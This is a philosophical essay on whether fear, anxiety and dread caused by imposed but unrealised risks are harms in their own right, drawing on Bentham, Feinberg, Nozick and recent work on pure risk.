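# Fear, dread and anxiety as harms of imposed risk

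## Risk, harm, and the feelings of people who know they are in danger

Some acts endanger other people without injuring anyone. A driver runs a red light and hits nobody, or a factory operates for years beside a tank that could have burst. People who learn of such a danger often feel afraid, and they can lose sleep and money because of the fear even though the accident never happens. Philosophers ask whether that fear is a harm in its own right. Courts have to decide whether anyone should pay compensation for it, and psychologists try to measure it.

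In a hypothetical case, a man stores crates of explosives in his garden shed for a year. He is careful, nothing explodes, and at the end of the year he sells them. In one version, the family next door never finds out. They sleep well, and the children play by the fence. In the other, the family learns in the second week what is in the shed. The parents begin to sleep badly, move the children's beds to the far side of the house, call off a grandmother's summer visit and shelve their plans for an extension. The chance of an explosion is the same in both versions, and the family's house is undamaged in both.

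### Risk and harm

The neighbour imposes a risk on the family whether or not the family knows about it. Imposing a risk means raising the chance of harm to someone else, usually without that person's consent, and the neighbour never asked for the family's. In much of the philosophical writing, including Maheshwari's *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking* (2024), risk is simply the probability of a bad outcome. Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, adds that the size of a risk also depends on how bad the outcome would be. On this account, a shed of fireworks is a smaller risk than a shed of dynamite with the same chance of going off.

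Because the explosives never go off, this is a pure risk, meaning an imposed risk that never results in the injury risked. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, defines the term in much the same way, but other philosophers use it more narrowly. For Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, and for Stefánsson, replying to Rowe, a risk is pure only if the harm risked never occurs and the person at risk doesn't know about the risk. Rowe points out that once she knows, she may suffer fear or anxiety, which are harms distinct from the risk, and the case is no longer pure. Smith, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, calls a risk pure when the person at risk has, by stipulation, suffered no actual harm. If "pure" already means that nobody suffered harm, then calling the risk pure cannot show that a family who knew about the explosives suffered none. The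 broader definition leaves open whether they did.

Philosophers who set the victim's knowledge aside do so to find out whether being at risk is bad for a person in itself, before she feels anything. Rowe imagines that Beth has a machine that spins twenty lottery balls and, if ball 13 comes out, fires a gun at Adam, who is sitting unaware on a park bench. If someone could predict with certainty that ball 13 would stay in, a guardian of Adam's interests who knew of the prediction would pay nothing to remove the risk, so Rowe concludes that the risk alone does nothing to Adam. Stefánsson replies that if anyone could predict the draw with certainty, the true probability was zero and Adam never faced a risk, but that where the chance is real, Beth harms him as soon as she presses the button. They disagree about what a probability is, which has nothing to do with Adam's state of mind. The family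 that knows about the crates has had bad nights whichever philosopher is right about Adam.

Fear also depends on how likely people believe harm to be, which may differ from the real chance. A family convinced that the crates held dynamite would have lain awake even if they held sand, while one that trusted the neighbour completely might have slept well near real dynamite.

On the ordinary comparative view, a harm leaves a person worse off than she would otherwise have been, so the family's bad nights are compared with the year they would have had beside an empty shed. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* contrasts this view with a rival on which people suffer harm only if they are badly off, and defends a combination in which either condition is enough. Parents who sleep seven hours instead of eight are worse off without being badly off, so the comparative view counts the lost hour as a harm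 and the rival may not. *What it means for an event to harm*, an article on theories of harming, describes a limited sense in which an event harms someone if she would have been better off in some respect without it. In that sense, the lost hour is a harm even if the scare also brought the parents closer together.

Rowe and Stefánsson both use another account, from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defines a harm as a setback to a legitimate interest. Rowe explains that Feinberg separates welfare interests, such as physical health, which people need to pursue any goals at all, from ulterior interests, which are the goals themselves, such as a successful career. The informed family has setbacks of both kinds, since sleep is part of health and the extension was one of their goals.

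The worry is not quite the same thing as the lost sleep or the extension, though. An experiential harm consists in how a person's life feels to them, as pain or distress does. *What it means for an event to harm* borrows a contrast from the philosopher Ben Bradley between smoking, which is harmful because of what it causes, such as lung cancer, and being in pain, which is harmful in itself. Worry may be like smoking, bad for the parents because it ruins their sleep and spoils their plans, or it may be like pain, bad even for a parent who sleeps soundly and changes nothing.

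### Fear, anxiety and dread

Fear is an unpleasant response to a danger the person can identify. Anxiety is lasting unease about a danger that is uncertain or hard to identify. The mother feels fear when she hears a bang from the shed at two in the morning. She feels anxiety during the quiet weeks, when she wonders whether the neighbour still keeps the shed cool and dry.

Medical writers distinguish fear from anxiety mostly by time. *Clinical features and genetic mechanisms of anxiety, fear, and avoidance*, a review of five anxiety disorders, describes fear as a response to an immediate threat and anxiety as diffuse unease about the future without a specific external stimulus. Taken strictly, the last condition would mean that the family is not anxious, because a shed full of explosives is a specific stimulus. The philosopher Kurth's (2018) account in *The Anxious Mind* fits the case better.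 Kurth takes anxiety to be an aversive response to "problematic uncertainty", meaning a threat, danger or challenge that may or may not be real or come to pass. On this account anxiety is always about something, though an anxious mood need not be.

The distinction is between two feelings and should not be read as a claim about two separate systems in the brain. Didier, Grogans and colleagues (2025), in *Fear, anxiety, and the extended amygdala*, analysed scans of 295 adults who were waiting for an electric shock, delivered together with an unpleasant photograph and a matching sound. In some trials a countdown showed exactly when the shock would come. In others the numbers appeared in random order and the wait lasted from about 9 to 30 seconds. Participants rated their fear and anxiety clearly higher when they could not tell when the shock would come, but the two brain regions that popular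 theories assign to fear and to anxiety responded to both kinds of wait to nearly the same degree. *A shared threat-anticipation circuit is dynamically engaged at different moments* (2025) reports that the same circuit was active in both conditions, but its activity stayed high while a threat was uncertain and distant and surged briefly when a threat was certain and close. This pattern suits the everyday idea of anxiety as the feeling that lasts. The countdown experiment only loosely matches the family's situation, because the volunteers knew that the shock would come and were unsure only of the moment, while the parents do not know whether anything will happen at all.

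Dread is the unpleasantness of waiting for something bad that one expects. Whether the parents feel it depends on what they expect. If they think an explosion unlikely, they are anxious; if they have convinced themselves that the shed will go up sooner or later, they dread it. Dawson and Johnson (2026), in *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences*, separate the emotions that a gambler feels while the roulette wheel spins from the emotions she feels once it stops. Their model splits the value of a delayed gamble into two terms:

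U = U_C + U_A

U_C is the pleasure or displeasure that the gambler expects from the outcome. U_A is the pleasure or displeasure she expects from the wait, added up over every moment, with dread counting against the gamble and savoring, or pleasant anticipation, counting in its favour. The model concerns people who choose their risks, which the family did not, but the same distinction applies to their year beside the shed. The outcome did them no harm, because nothing exploded, but the waiting harmed them each night, and a second year would have added to the harm.

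Researchers do not always use "dread" to mean a feeling. *Social discounting of pain* reports that some use it for the state of anticipating pain, some for the weight people give that anticipation when choosing when to suffer, and some for both. The paper uses the word for the choice of sooner pain and takes no position on what the chooser feels. If a woman asks her dentist for the earliest appointment, her request is evidence of dread, which is the feeling she would have had during the weeks of waiting.

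These feelings also do some good. Kurth argues that anxiety prompts people to reduce a risk and to gather information about it, and gives the example of Henry Marsh, a neurosurgeon who has done more than 400 brain operations and takes rising anxiety as the signal to stop cutting. The parents who moved the children's beds were acting on their anxiety. Kurth also distinguishes an episode of anxiety from the trait, a person's standing tendency to feel anxious, and treats each episode as a result of both the trait and the situation. The neighbour created the situation, but a nervous family would have been much more distressed than a placid one beside the same shed, which makes it harder to say how much of the distress he caused.

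### Three questions about the family

The family's distress is clearly a harm if it has damaged something else, such as the parents' health. It is harder to say whether worry that damages nothing else is a harm. Such worry may feel as bad as many pains that everybody counts as harms, but people can lie awake over almost anything, including the religion of the person next door, and few would say that person harms them by living there and praying. Maheshwari's 2021 paper distinguishes the claim that being at risk is itself a loss of well-being from the claim that a risk does harm through its consequences, including psychological distress. The parents' distress is one of those consequences, so a person can reject everything Stefánsson says about Adam and still hold that the neighbour harmed the family by distressing them.

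Finding that the family's distress is a harm does not automatically justify a ban, which would stop the neighbour from storing the explosives, or a payment, which would let him continue but compensate the family. Driving to work endangers strangers, yet Maheshwari's 2024 paper treats it as an act whose benefits seem to outweigh the reasons against it. The paper also discusses the philosopher Shelly Kagan's worry that if morality forbade every act that carried a small risk of harming someone, hardly any ordinary act would be permitted. It is also not obvious that a ban needs a harm to support it, since an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off. Placani's *When the Risk of Harm Harms* asks separately whether a risk is a wrong and whether it is a harm, and argues that risks people deliberately impose on others without consent can be both. Robert Nozick made the fear that people feel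 in advance part of an argument for prohibition.

Compensation is more closely tied to harm. Rowe notes that many people believe a victim of wrongdoing has a claim to compensation only if she also suffered harm, and tort law, the law of civil wrongs, is concerned with foreseeable loss or harm. On that view, the family is owed no compensation unless its distress counts as harm. Rowe also mentions David McCarthy's argument that people can owe compensation for a risk that harmed nobody. If McCarthy is right, even the family that never found out may have a claim.

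If a third party breaks the news, it is unclear who is responsible for the distress. Suppose the neighbour kept quiet and a delivery driver, who had recognised the labels on the crates, told the parents. The parents would have slept if either man had been absent, so the comparative test picks out both, but it gives no way to divide the responsibility between them. Most people would want to thank the driver, who gave the parents the chance to move the beds. They might feel differently if he had told them that the shed could blow up any day when he knew the chance was tiny, or if he had told them after the lorry had gone, when they could do nothing except lie awake over what might have happened. The same puzzle arises on a much larger scale when researchers publish estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe.

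### What each kind of evidence can settle

Philosophers test a definition of harm by looking for a case in which it leads to a conclusion that nobody can accept. The neighbour's religion is such a case for the view that every unpleasant feeling is a harm to the person who has it. Measurement cannot replace this kind of argument, but it is needed to find out how badly the parents slept.

Experimenters can measure distress, and because they control the threat, they can also tell what caused it. Some can also estimate roughly how much people would give up to avoid it. In *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*, Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2013) let volunteers choose between larger and smaller numbers of painful shocks at different delays. On about a third of the choices, the volunteers took the larger number because they preferred to have the pain sooner. The longest delay was around fifteen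 minutes, so the experiment is a poor model of living with a danger for a year. Studies of disasters and near-disasters cover years, but in those cases fear tends to arrive along with evacuation, lost income or falling house prices, and researchers have to separate the effects afterwards.

Court rulings show which claims institutions accept, but they are weaker evidence about suffering. A judge may believe everything a frightened claimant says and still reject her claim because of concerns about proof in later cases or how many other people could bring the same claim. Surveys show how many people report worry, which a ruling about one household cannot. But someone who ticks "very worried" may feel little distress, and changing the wording of the question can change the total.

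## Philosophical arguments on whether fear is a harm in its own right

Few philosophers of risk would deny that the parents beside the shed had a distressing year. They tend to mention such distress early and then set it aside, because they want to know whether the danger would have harmed the family even if nobody had felt any distress. Their reasons for doing so are easy to mistake for reasons to think that fear is not a harm.

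### Harm from the danger and harm from the distress

According to what Maheshwari (2021) calls the Harm View, imposing a pure risk is wrong because the risk harms someone. On the Constitutive Claim, the risk itself does the harm, by frustrating a person's preference for safety or setting back their interest in running their own life. On the Contingent Claim, the harm comes from the risk's consequences, such as distress. Maheshwari finds only the Contingent Claim defensible. She argues that the accounts behind the Constitutive Claim trivialise or undermine the moral importance of risk, or have odd implications when the risked injury happens.

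Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, criticizes the same two accounts in more detail, using a story about housemates. Shooter comes into Target's room while she is asleep and plays Russian roulette with the gun pointed at her. No bullet fires, and Shooter never does it again.

Bowen argues that Shooter did not harm Target by frustrating her wish not to be at risk. People want to be safe because they want not to be hurt, he says, and frustrating a wish of this kind harms a person only if she also misses what she wanted it for. In his comparison, Dan hopes for snow in the mountains so that he can ski. The snow falls, but Dan never goes skiing, so the snow does him no good. Another possible explanation is that Shooter took away some of Target's options, as a trap laid on a path takes away the option of walking there. But Target was asleep and choosing nothing. The explanation also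 fails for a baby, who has no autonomy to lose, although playing Russian roulette with a baby is plainly a serious matter. Zhou defends the wish-based account in *Undesirably risky affairs*, while conceding that it is widely unpopular.

In Bowen's example, Shooter exposes Target to a risk without her knowledge. If Shooter confesses the next morning, Bowen writes, Target may fear a repeat, buy a lock, spend time at friends' houses or even move, and in all of these cases Shooter may have harmed her. He calls these harms contingent and "downstream" from the risk. He grants that they matter morally but leaves them out because Shooter did something serious even if Target never hears about it, so her distress cannot explain why the act was serious. Maheshwari also finds that distress and other consequences make a risk harmful in too few cases to explain in general why imposing risks is wrong.

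"Contingent" here means that whether a risk causes distress depends on who finds out and how they react. It doesn't imply that the distress is any less bad when it occurs. Pushing someone is also contingently harmful, since some people keep their balance, but a broken wrist is still clearly a harm. The Contingent Claim itself depends on distress being a harm, because otherwise a risk that caused only distress would harm nobody.

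Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, is more explicit. In a footnote he counts emotional distress as material harm, like broken bones and unlike the "nonmaterial" loss of options that he thinks a pure risk can cause. He needs a long argument about autonomy to explain why putting other people at risk calls for justification. Fear doesn't need that argument, because harming people already calls for justification. If distress is material harm, frightening people always calls for justification too, even when there is no real danger. Often there is a good one. A doctor who tells a patient that her scan shows a tumour frightens her badly and is right to do it. The neighbour would need a comparable justification for his crates.

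### Bentham's alarm

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism, judged acts by the pleasure and pain they produce, and he counted fear as a separate harm. *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) divides the mischief of an act into a primary part, which falls on particular people, and a secondary part, which spreads through the community. The secondary part consists of alarm, the "pain of apprehension" people feel when they think the same thing might happen to them, and danger, the chance that it will.

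Bentham's example is a highway robbery. The traveller loses his money and is afraid of what the robber will do if he doesn't hand it over, and his creditor and his son lose the shares they each expected. These harms are all part of the primary mischief. When the newspapers report the robbery, people who use the road feel alarm, a pain that varies with how often they travel it, how near they live, how much money they carry and how brave they are. The danger arises because the robbery may give somebody else the idea, and because every unpunished robbery weakens the fear of the law and the sense of shame that hold other robbers back. Bentham judges the alarm to be milder than the victim's suffering but "much superior" in total because so many people feel it.

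He insists that alarm and danger are distinct, since either can occur without the other. A false report of a robbery alarms a neighbourhood without making it less safe, and a neighbourhood that suspects nothing may be about to suffer a string of robberies. The family that never found out about the shed was in danger but not alarmed.

Bentham can also count alarm as a harm more easily than danger. Danger, he writes, is "nothing but the chance of pain", so it matters because of a pain that may never come, while alarm is already a pain. Rowe and Stefánsson's disagreement about whether the lottery machine harmed Adam on his park bench doesn't cast doubt on whether alarm is a harm, because Adam felt none.

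Bentham's account fits the case of the shed less well than the case of the road. He thinks people feel alarm only when they can picture a victim, and he says tax evasion alarms nobody because the people it hurts are uncertain and out of sight. The parents had seen nobody blown up and were frightened anyway. Their fear is closer to the traveller's own fear of a beating, which Bentham puts in the primary mischief. He counts fear as a harm whether it belongs there or under alarm. He also counts the alarm of a timid man who has believed a silly rumour, at whatever strength the man feels it, but two other thinkers give reasons to hesitate over counting such alarm in this way.

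### Groundless pains and passing hurts

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that nobody should fear death, because the dead feel nothing. In a letter preserved in Diogenes Laertius's *Vitae philosophorum*, a collection of philosophers' lives, he calls a man foolish for admitting that death will not hurt when it comes but fearing it because the prospect hurts now. Epicurus writes that something that causes no trouble when it is present causes "only a groundless pain in the expectation".

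Epicurus's argument applies only to things that are harmless when they arrive, and an explosion that burns a child is not harmless. The parents' fear passes his test even though nothing exploded, because the test concerns what the feared event would be like if it came. Even when the feared thing is harmless, Epicurus still calls the fear a pain. The man who dreads death is mistaken because he gives his own dread as the reason for dreading it, which is circular. None of this excuses a prankster who posts a rubber snake through a nervous man's letterbox, because the prankster hurt the man even though the snake could not have. Epicurus's cure for such fears is to understand that their object is harmless, but whether people who fail to take the cure are to blame for their fear is a separate question.

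Feinberg raises a different difficulty, about how slight a fear can be and still count as a harm. Bowen reports that, for Feinberg, preventing harm to others is enough to count in favour of a criminal law. If every slight worry were a harm, there would then be some reason to criminalise whatever caused it. Feinberg's definition of harm as a setback to interests excludes most slight worries, because a person can be hurt without any of her interests being set back. *Harm* (Cohen, 2018) builds on Feinberg's account to argue that open and honest discussion at universities may leave some people feeling hurt but does not harm them, so they have no claim to protection from it. *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury* gives an example of a trivial hurt involving fear, in which a motorist cuts in too sharply and causes another driver "a moment of alarm".

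The driver has forgotten about it by the next junction, but the parents, who lost sleep and gave up their extension, are well over Feinberg's threshold. The hard case is a mother who is miserable for a year but sleeps, works and keeps all her plans. If interests are only things like health and careers, she was hurt for a year without being harmed, which is difficult to believe. A follower of Feinberg can answer that people also have an interest in peace of mind, which the philosopher Seth Lazar, in a passage that Bowen discusses, names among the benefits of being secure. On that view, the mother was harmed. But the motorist also disturbed someone's peace of mind, so the line between hurt and harm now depends on how much disturbance is too much, which the definition does not settle.

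Another option is to call all of it "harm" but be strict about what follows from a harm. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* discusses a passage in which Zohny and colleagues take this view. They write that people constantly interfere with one another's mental states in ways that are harmful on any plausible meaning of the word, but that nobody has a right to be protected from. Their example is a person whose loved one sincerely tells her that she is a disappointment. Similarly, the neighbour whose religion keeps the man next door awake harms him in a thin sense, but the man has no claim against him. Bowen's definition of harm also works this way, since he notes that someone who justifiably fights off an attacker still harms the attacker.

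Feinberg's narrower usage makes sense if calling something a harm is already a large part of the case for a law against it. The broad usage is better for judging how badly a scare affected someone's life, because it counts a bad night as a harm.

### Symptoms, double counting and sedatives

Fear can be bad in itself even when it is a symptom of risk, just as toothache is a symptom of decay and also keeps the patient up at night. Fear can also occur without any danger, as when a family lies awake beside crates that hold only sand. A reviewer of Oberdiek's paper for Jotwell, a website on which legal scholars review recent work, calls emotional distress a "second-order" effect, which cannot show that imposing a risk is wrong. The reviewer is right about risk, as Target's case shows, but the distress can still be bad. A sceptic may say that fear is only a symptom and that sensible people deal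 with its cause. This is a good point about what to do first when the danger is real, because taking the crates away ends both the danger and the fear, while soothing the parents ends only the fear.

Holding both the danger and the fear against the neighbour can also seem like counting one thing twice. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance of an explosion that would do £500,000 of damage, so the expected loss is £500. Suppose also that a year of fear is as bad for the family as losing £2,000.

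| | Expected loss from the danger | Cost of the fear |
|---|---|---|
| Family beside explosives, informed | £500 | £2,000 |
| Family beside explosives, unaware | £500 | £0 |
| Family beside sand, believing it to be explosives | £0 | £2,000 |

The columns change independently, so they measure different things, as the two terms do in Dawson and Johnson's model of gambles.

Adding fear to a sum that already includes it is double counting. Bowen describes a woman, Bloggs, who would be compensated so well for a certain harm that she does not care whether it happens, but who still wants not to be at risk of it. He finds this wish very odd. Her anxiety about the risk cannot explain it, he argues, because the compensation that leaves her indifferent already covers that anxiety. An extra payment for her fear would compensate her for it twice. Similarly, if the parents say they would pay £2,500 to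 have the crates removed, that price already includes their fear.

Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Security and Distribution, or Should You Care about Merely Possible Losses?*, makes a related objection to the philosopher Jonathan Herington. Herington argues that people who risk losing basic goods lose something valuable, which he calls security, whether or not they lose the goods. Mintz-Woo agrees that feeling insecure is unpleasant and unwanted. But any account that measures well-being by feelings or preferences already includes this, so the extra value adds nothing for felt insecurity. He also disputes Herington's main evidence, a study in which poor sugarcane farmers showed weaker cognitive function before the harvest than after it. Mintz-Woo points out that the researchers attributed the effect to poverty, not to worry about the crop, and that 316 of the farmers, tested after the harvest but before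 payment, when the risk was over, did about as well as the full sample. Fear should therefore be counted once, as a feeling, and this study gives no reason to think that it also impaired the farmers' cognition.

A more troubling objection is that, if fear is the harm, the neighbour could prevent it by keeping the family ignorant or undo it by secretly sedating them. Both are appalling ways to treat people, so a critic may conclude that fear was not what was wrong with the crates.

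The example shows only that fear was not the sole wrong. Bowen's point about babies also applies, since storing explosives beside a baby is wrong even if the baby sleeps soundly. Maheshwari (2024) explains the wrong without appealing to feelings, arguing that risking someone's death is wrong because killing is wrong, and that the more wrong an act is, the more wrong it is to risk doing it. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, locate the wrong partly in how the person imposing a risk, who has a kind of dominating power over the people bearing it, treats them. On either explanation, the neighbour who keeps quiet still wrongs the family, even though he spares them fear. He also deprives them of the useful side of anxiety, since parents who don't know of the danger will not move the beds.

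The objection is a much bigger problem for a strict hedonist, who holds that well-being consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain. Bowen observes that, for a hedonist, taking away someone's options harms her only if it makes her life feel worse. A hedonist who also believed that pure risks are wrong only because they harm people would have to conclude that a secret risk is not wrong if it never materialises.

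Suppose the lorry has taken the crates away, but the mother still wakes at every bang. Nobody would find it appalling for a doctor to give her a sedative now that the danger is over. The doctor would plainly be helping her, which would be hard to explain if her bad nights were not a harm.

### Mild, brief and unfounded fears

Almost any account of harm will count what happened to the parents as a harm. The accounts differ over smaller fears and unfounded ones.

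Bowen uses the all-things-considered comparative account, on which an event harms someone only if it leaves her worse off overall. On this account, a scare that makes a family test its smoke alarms, and so survive a fire, does not harm the family. Unruh prefers to consider harm in particular respects. In Unruh's example, a footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal may be better off for having scored, but the twisted ankle still harms her. The scare would also be a harm in this sense. *What it means for an event to harm* defends the causal account, on which an event harms a person if it causes her to be worse off. The comparative and causal accounts can differ about habitual worriers. If the mother would have spent the year fretting just as much over the boiler, she is no worse off than she would have been without the crates, so they did not harm her on the comparative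 account. They still caused her bad nights, so they can count as a harm on the causal account.

Other accounts count fewer fears as harms. The non-comparative view, on which a harm consists in being badly off, leaves out most small fears. Unruh's hybrid account includes them because it combines this view with the comparative one and treats being worse off as enough. Rabenberg, in *Harm*, describes Seana Shiffrin's account, on which a harm is a condition so foreign to a person that it produces "a substantial clash" or a severe gulf between the condition and her will. On this account, terror that keeps somebody indoors would be a harm, but background unease would not.

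| Account of harm | Mild unease for months | A moment's alarm | Fear of a danger that does not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse off overall | Yes, unless something outweighs it | Yes, slightly, unless something outweighs it | Yes |
| Worse off in some respect | Yes | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Caused to be worse off | Yes, even if she would have worried about something else | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Badly off | No | Only if extreme | Only if severe |
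| Setback to interests | Only if it damages health, plans or peace of mind enough | No | Only if it does the same damage |
| Clash with the will | No | Only if overwhelming | Only if overwhelming |

The answers in the last column depend on how bad the fear is, not on whether it is accurate. A family terrified of sand suffers as much as one equally terrified of dynamite. But the accuracy of the fear can affect who caused the harm. In an earlier paper, Feinberg writes that bad luck and natural events can defeat a person's interests, but only human beings can invade them, including the person herself if she acts negligently or perversely. A man who labels his sandbags "dynamite" as a joke has invaded his neighbours' interests. If he labels them "sand" and the neighbours refuse to believe it, they may have invaded their own interests.

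The accounts also lead to very different results when many people are briefly afraid. Suppose a television station frightens a million viewers with a false flood warning and corrects it within a minute. On Feinberg's account, if the fright set back nobody's interests, the station harmed nobody, however many people were watching. On the comparative account, it harmed each frightened viewer slightly, and Bentham would have added those harms together.

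## Nozick's argument for prohibiting acts that people fear

As a utilitarian, Bentham could add up many people's small fears and count the total against an act. The American philosopher Robert Nozick rejected utilitarianism, but in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he also thought that fear spread across many people could justify a ban. He defends a minimal state, which protects its citizens against violence, theft and fraud, enforces their contracts and does little else. He starts from individual rights, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* describes as side constraints. They limit what anyone may do to a person, even when violating them would produce a better result overall.

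Nozick pictures these rights as a line around each person. A boundary crossing is an act that intrudes on what the line protects, such as breaking a stranger's arm or driving off in her car. Consent permits a crossing, which is why boxers do not violate each other's rights by landing punches.

### Why punish a man who pays for the damage?

Nozick asks whether the law should forbid boundary crossings or allow them as long as the person who crosses pays for the harm. Forbidding an act, in his sense, means penalizing the culprit on top of whatever he owes the victim. Full compensation leaves the victim no worse off than she would have been without the act, assuming she takes reasonable steps to limit her losses. If she refuses to have her broken arm set, for example, her attacker doesn't owe her for the crooked bone. A fully compensated victim has by definition lost nothing overall, which raises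 the question of why the law should also punish the attacker.

Nozick gives two reasons unrelated to fear for prohibiting attacks rather than only requiring attackers to compensate their victims. First, some attackers escape, and a man who expects to escape has little reason to hold back if the only penalty for being caught is paying compensation. Second, full compensation divides the gains unfairly. Suppose an attacker would pay up to $5,000 for the right to break a woman's arm, and she would accept anything from $2,000 up. Any price in between would leave both of them better off in their own judgment, but full compensation gives her only $2,000 and leaves him the entire $3,000 gain. Nozick calls the price they would have negotiated beforehand market compensation. He thinks it is usually higher than full compensation, and that the best way to discover it is to let them negotiate.

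These reasons apply equally to the car and the arm. His remaining reason, which he counts among the most interesting, distinguishes the two cases.

### The broken arm and the borrowed car

A man hears that an acquaintance slipped in front of somebody's house, broke his arm and collected $2,000 after suing. He may think the acquaintance lucky, because $2,000 fully compensates for the injury. Then someone tells the man that he may break the man's arm during the next month, and that he will pay $2,000 if he does and nothing if he does not. Instead of feeling lucky, the man walks around apprehensive and jumps at noises behind him, although the possible injury and payment are the same as his acquaintance's.

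Nozick then imagines a whole society in which anyone may assault anyone else but must pay compensation afterwards. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a town of 50,000 people adopts such a law, attackers break 100 arms in the first year, and a year of apprehension is as bad for each resident as losing $200. The attackers pay the full $200,000 for the injuries, but nobody compensates the residents for their fear, which amounts to $10 million.

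Nozick sees two difficulties with making each attacker compensate his victim for her fear as well as for the injury to her arm. The victim spent the year afraid of being assaulted by someone, and this particular attacker did not cause that fear, so it is hard to see why he should pay for it. Even if he did, the 49,900 residents whom nobody attacked would receive nothing for their year of fear. In the invented town, their fear accounts for $9.98 million of the $10 million. General fear is the fear felt by everyone who lives under a system that permits a feared act, including those who never become victims.

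General fear resembles Bentham's alarm but has a different source. Bentham's travellers are alarmed because they have read about a robbery, whereas Nozick's townspeople are afraid because the law allows assault, and they would be afraid even before anyone's arm had been broken.

Some boundary crossings do not cause fear when people expect full compensation. Nozick says that if he heard someone might take his car in the next month and would fully compensate him for the taking and the inconvenience, he would not spend the month nervous and fearful. Most people would probably say the same about a car they could do without for a day or two. A man whose wife was about to give birth might not, since money would hardly make up for having no car when she went into labor.

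Nozick uses this contrast to distinguish private wrongs from public wrongs. People do not fear a private wrong if they know they will be fully compensated, and only the injured party needs compensation. They fear a public wrong even with that guarantee. A public wrong therefore harms people who never become victims, and each new attack raises everyone's fear of being attacked. Nozick concludes that the public has a legitimate interest in stopping such acts, whatever the attacker is willing to pay.

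The distinction between private and public wrongs does not match the usual one between civil and criminal law, because it depends on what people would fear if payment were certain, whereas real car thieves, for example, seldom pay their victims. It also does not measure how serious a wrong is. A swindler might drain a widow's savings and later repay her for the money and the distress. If people sure of such repayment would not worry about swindlers, his fraud would be a private wrong, though few people would call it minor.

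### Two ways round the argument

Fear may spread only because people hear about attacks. Nozick considers a scheme in which attackers compensate their victims immediately and bribe them to keep silent. Other people would not learn of the attacks, so they would have no new reason to think they are likely targets.

Nozick replies that people would still be afraid, because they would know that the system allowed this. They could not reassure themselves by reading the newspaper, because the bribes would keep assaults out of the news however many there were. The scheme could prevent fear only if people also did not know that the law allowed it. Nozick adds that these attacks would be hard to stop even under a ban, since victims who have taken the money will not complain.

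In the other escape, a man announces that he will assault people at will. He promises to compensate his victims and everyone his announcement frightens, including those he never touches. If he keeps his promise, he removes the reason for the ban, which was that the fear went uncompensated. In the town of 50,000, he would owe each resident $200, or $10 million in total. Breaking one person's arm would add $2,000, so the fear would cost him 5,000 times as much as the injury. Nozick observes that almost nobody could afford this.

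Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, a doctoral thesis on Nozick's book, calls the expense of compensation a practical consideration that still leaves a very rich person free to assault people. One of Nozick's two further replies is that residents would know that announcements were legal and might worry that they had missed one. No particular announcement would have caused this anxiety, so nobody would owe them compensation for it. Nozick concedes that such indirect fears may be too weak to justify banning announcements. A public register of announcements would weaken them further.

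In his other reply, Nozick returns to fair prices and considers whether the announcer should pay market compensation, the amount that people would have demanded beforehand for their consent. Fear looks different in hindsight from the way it feels at the time, so he thinks it almost impossible to work out that amount without negotiating with each person. But an announcer who negotiated would act only with people's consent, so he would no longer be crossing their boundaries, and he would have to leave alone any resident who refused.

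Rabinowitz finds this reply ambiguous. If the only problem is that fair prices are hard to discover, the objection to the billionaire is still practical, and he could go ahead if somebody invented a reliable way to price fear. If a price is fair only when people freely agree to it, the billionaire is not permitted to go ahead at all, but that is because he lacks their consent, not because they are afraid.

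Nozick does not consider a scheme in which the town sells licences to break arms. If 100 attackers paid $100,000 each, the council could send every resident $200. No attacker could complain about paying for fear he had not caused, because he would have known what the licence covered when he bought it. But the council would still have to guess how much money would compensate each person for the fear, and a flat $200 would leave the most nervous residents worse off. Nozick's argument is therefore most convincing if fear varies between people in ways that no authority can discover.

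### Why a generous offer still frightens people

Nozick's argument depends on people fearing things for which they will receive full payment, and he admits that this is puzzling. The man with the $2,000 promise knows that he will be no worse off, in his own view, if the attack comes. Even if the payment is $500 more than he needs, so that he would welcome the whole offer on balance, Nozick expects him to be afraid. The man might fear that the attacker will get carried away and do more than break his arm. Nozick rules out this explanation by promising payment for whatever happens, or by having a machine break the arm, which leaves it unclear what the man still fears.

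Nozick answers that "fear is not a global emotion". People can judge a package as a whole, but their fear focuses on parts of it, whatever they think of the rest. The man may approve of the $2,500 and still be afraid of having the bone broken. Likewise, a patient can be delighted to get a date for a knee replacement and terrified of the operation. In Dawson and Johnson's terms, the outcome can have a positive value while the wait has a negative one.

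Nozick does not explain which parts of a package frighten people. He suggests that the answer might come from the ordinary notion of physical pain or the psychological notion of an unconditioned aversive stimulus, which people recoil from without having learned to. He warns against assuming that only injury and pain count, because people may also dread humiliation or disgrace even if they will be compensated. In an endnote, he asks whether uncertainty makes the fear stronger. Didier and colleagues' countdown experiment gives some evidence that it does.

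The example of the knee patient also gives a reason not to ban things simply because people fear them. Nobody would prohibit knee replacements to spare patients the anxious wait. Nozick can explain the difference, because the patient, unlike the man in the street, has agreed to what causes the fear.

### Where the argument stops

Nozick limits the argument to acts that cross somebody's boundary. In his view, an act that merely leaves other people worse off does not raise the question of prohibition. A man who prays at home crosses no boundary, so his neighbour's fear of his religion, however strong, is no reason to ban his prayers. Acts done with prior consent are also exempt. Someone who worries that he might foolishly agree to something can protect himself with a contract, and Nozick thinks it unreasonable to restrict other people because of a person's fear of himself.

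The argument does not fit the case of the explosives in the shed well. Storing them raises the chance of a boundary crossing without making one certain, and Nozick has separate rules for acts that are only risky. The neighbour also frightened just one family, which he could have identified and compensated. Fear would be general only if the law let anyone store explosives next to anyone else.

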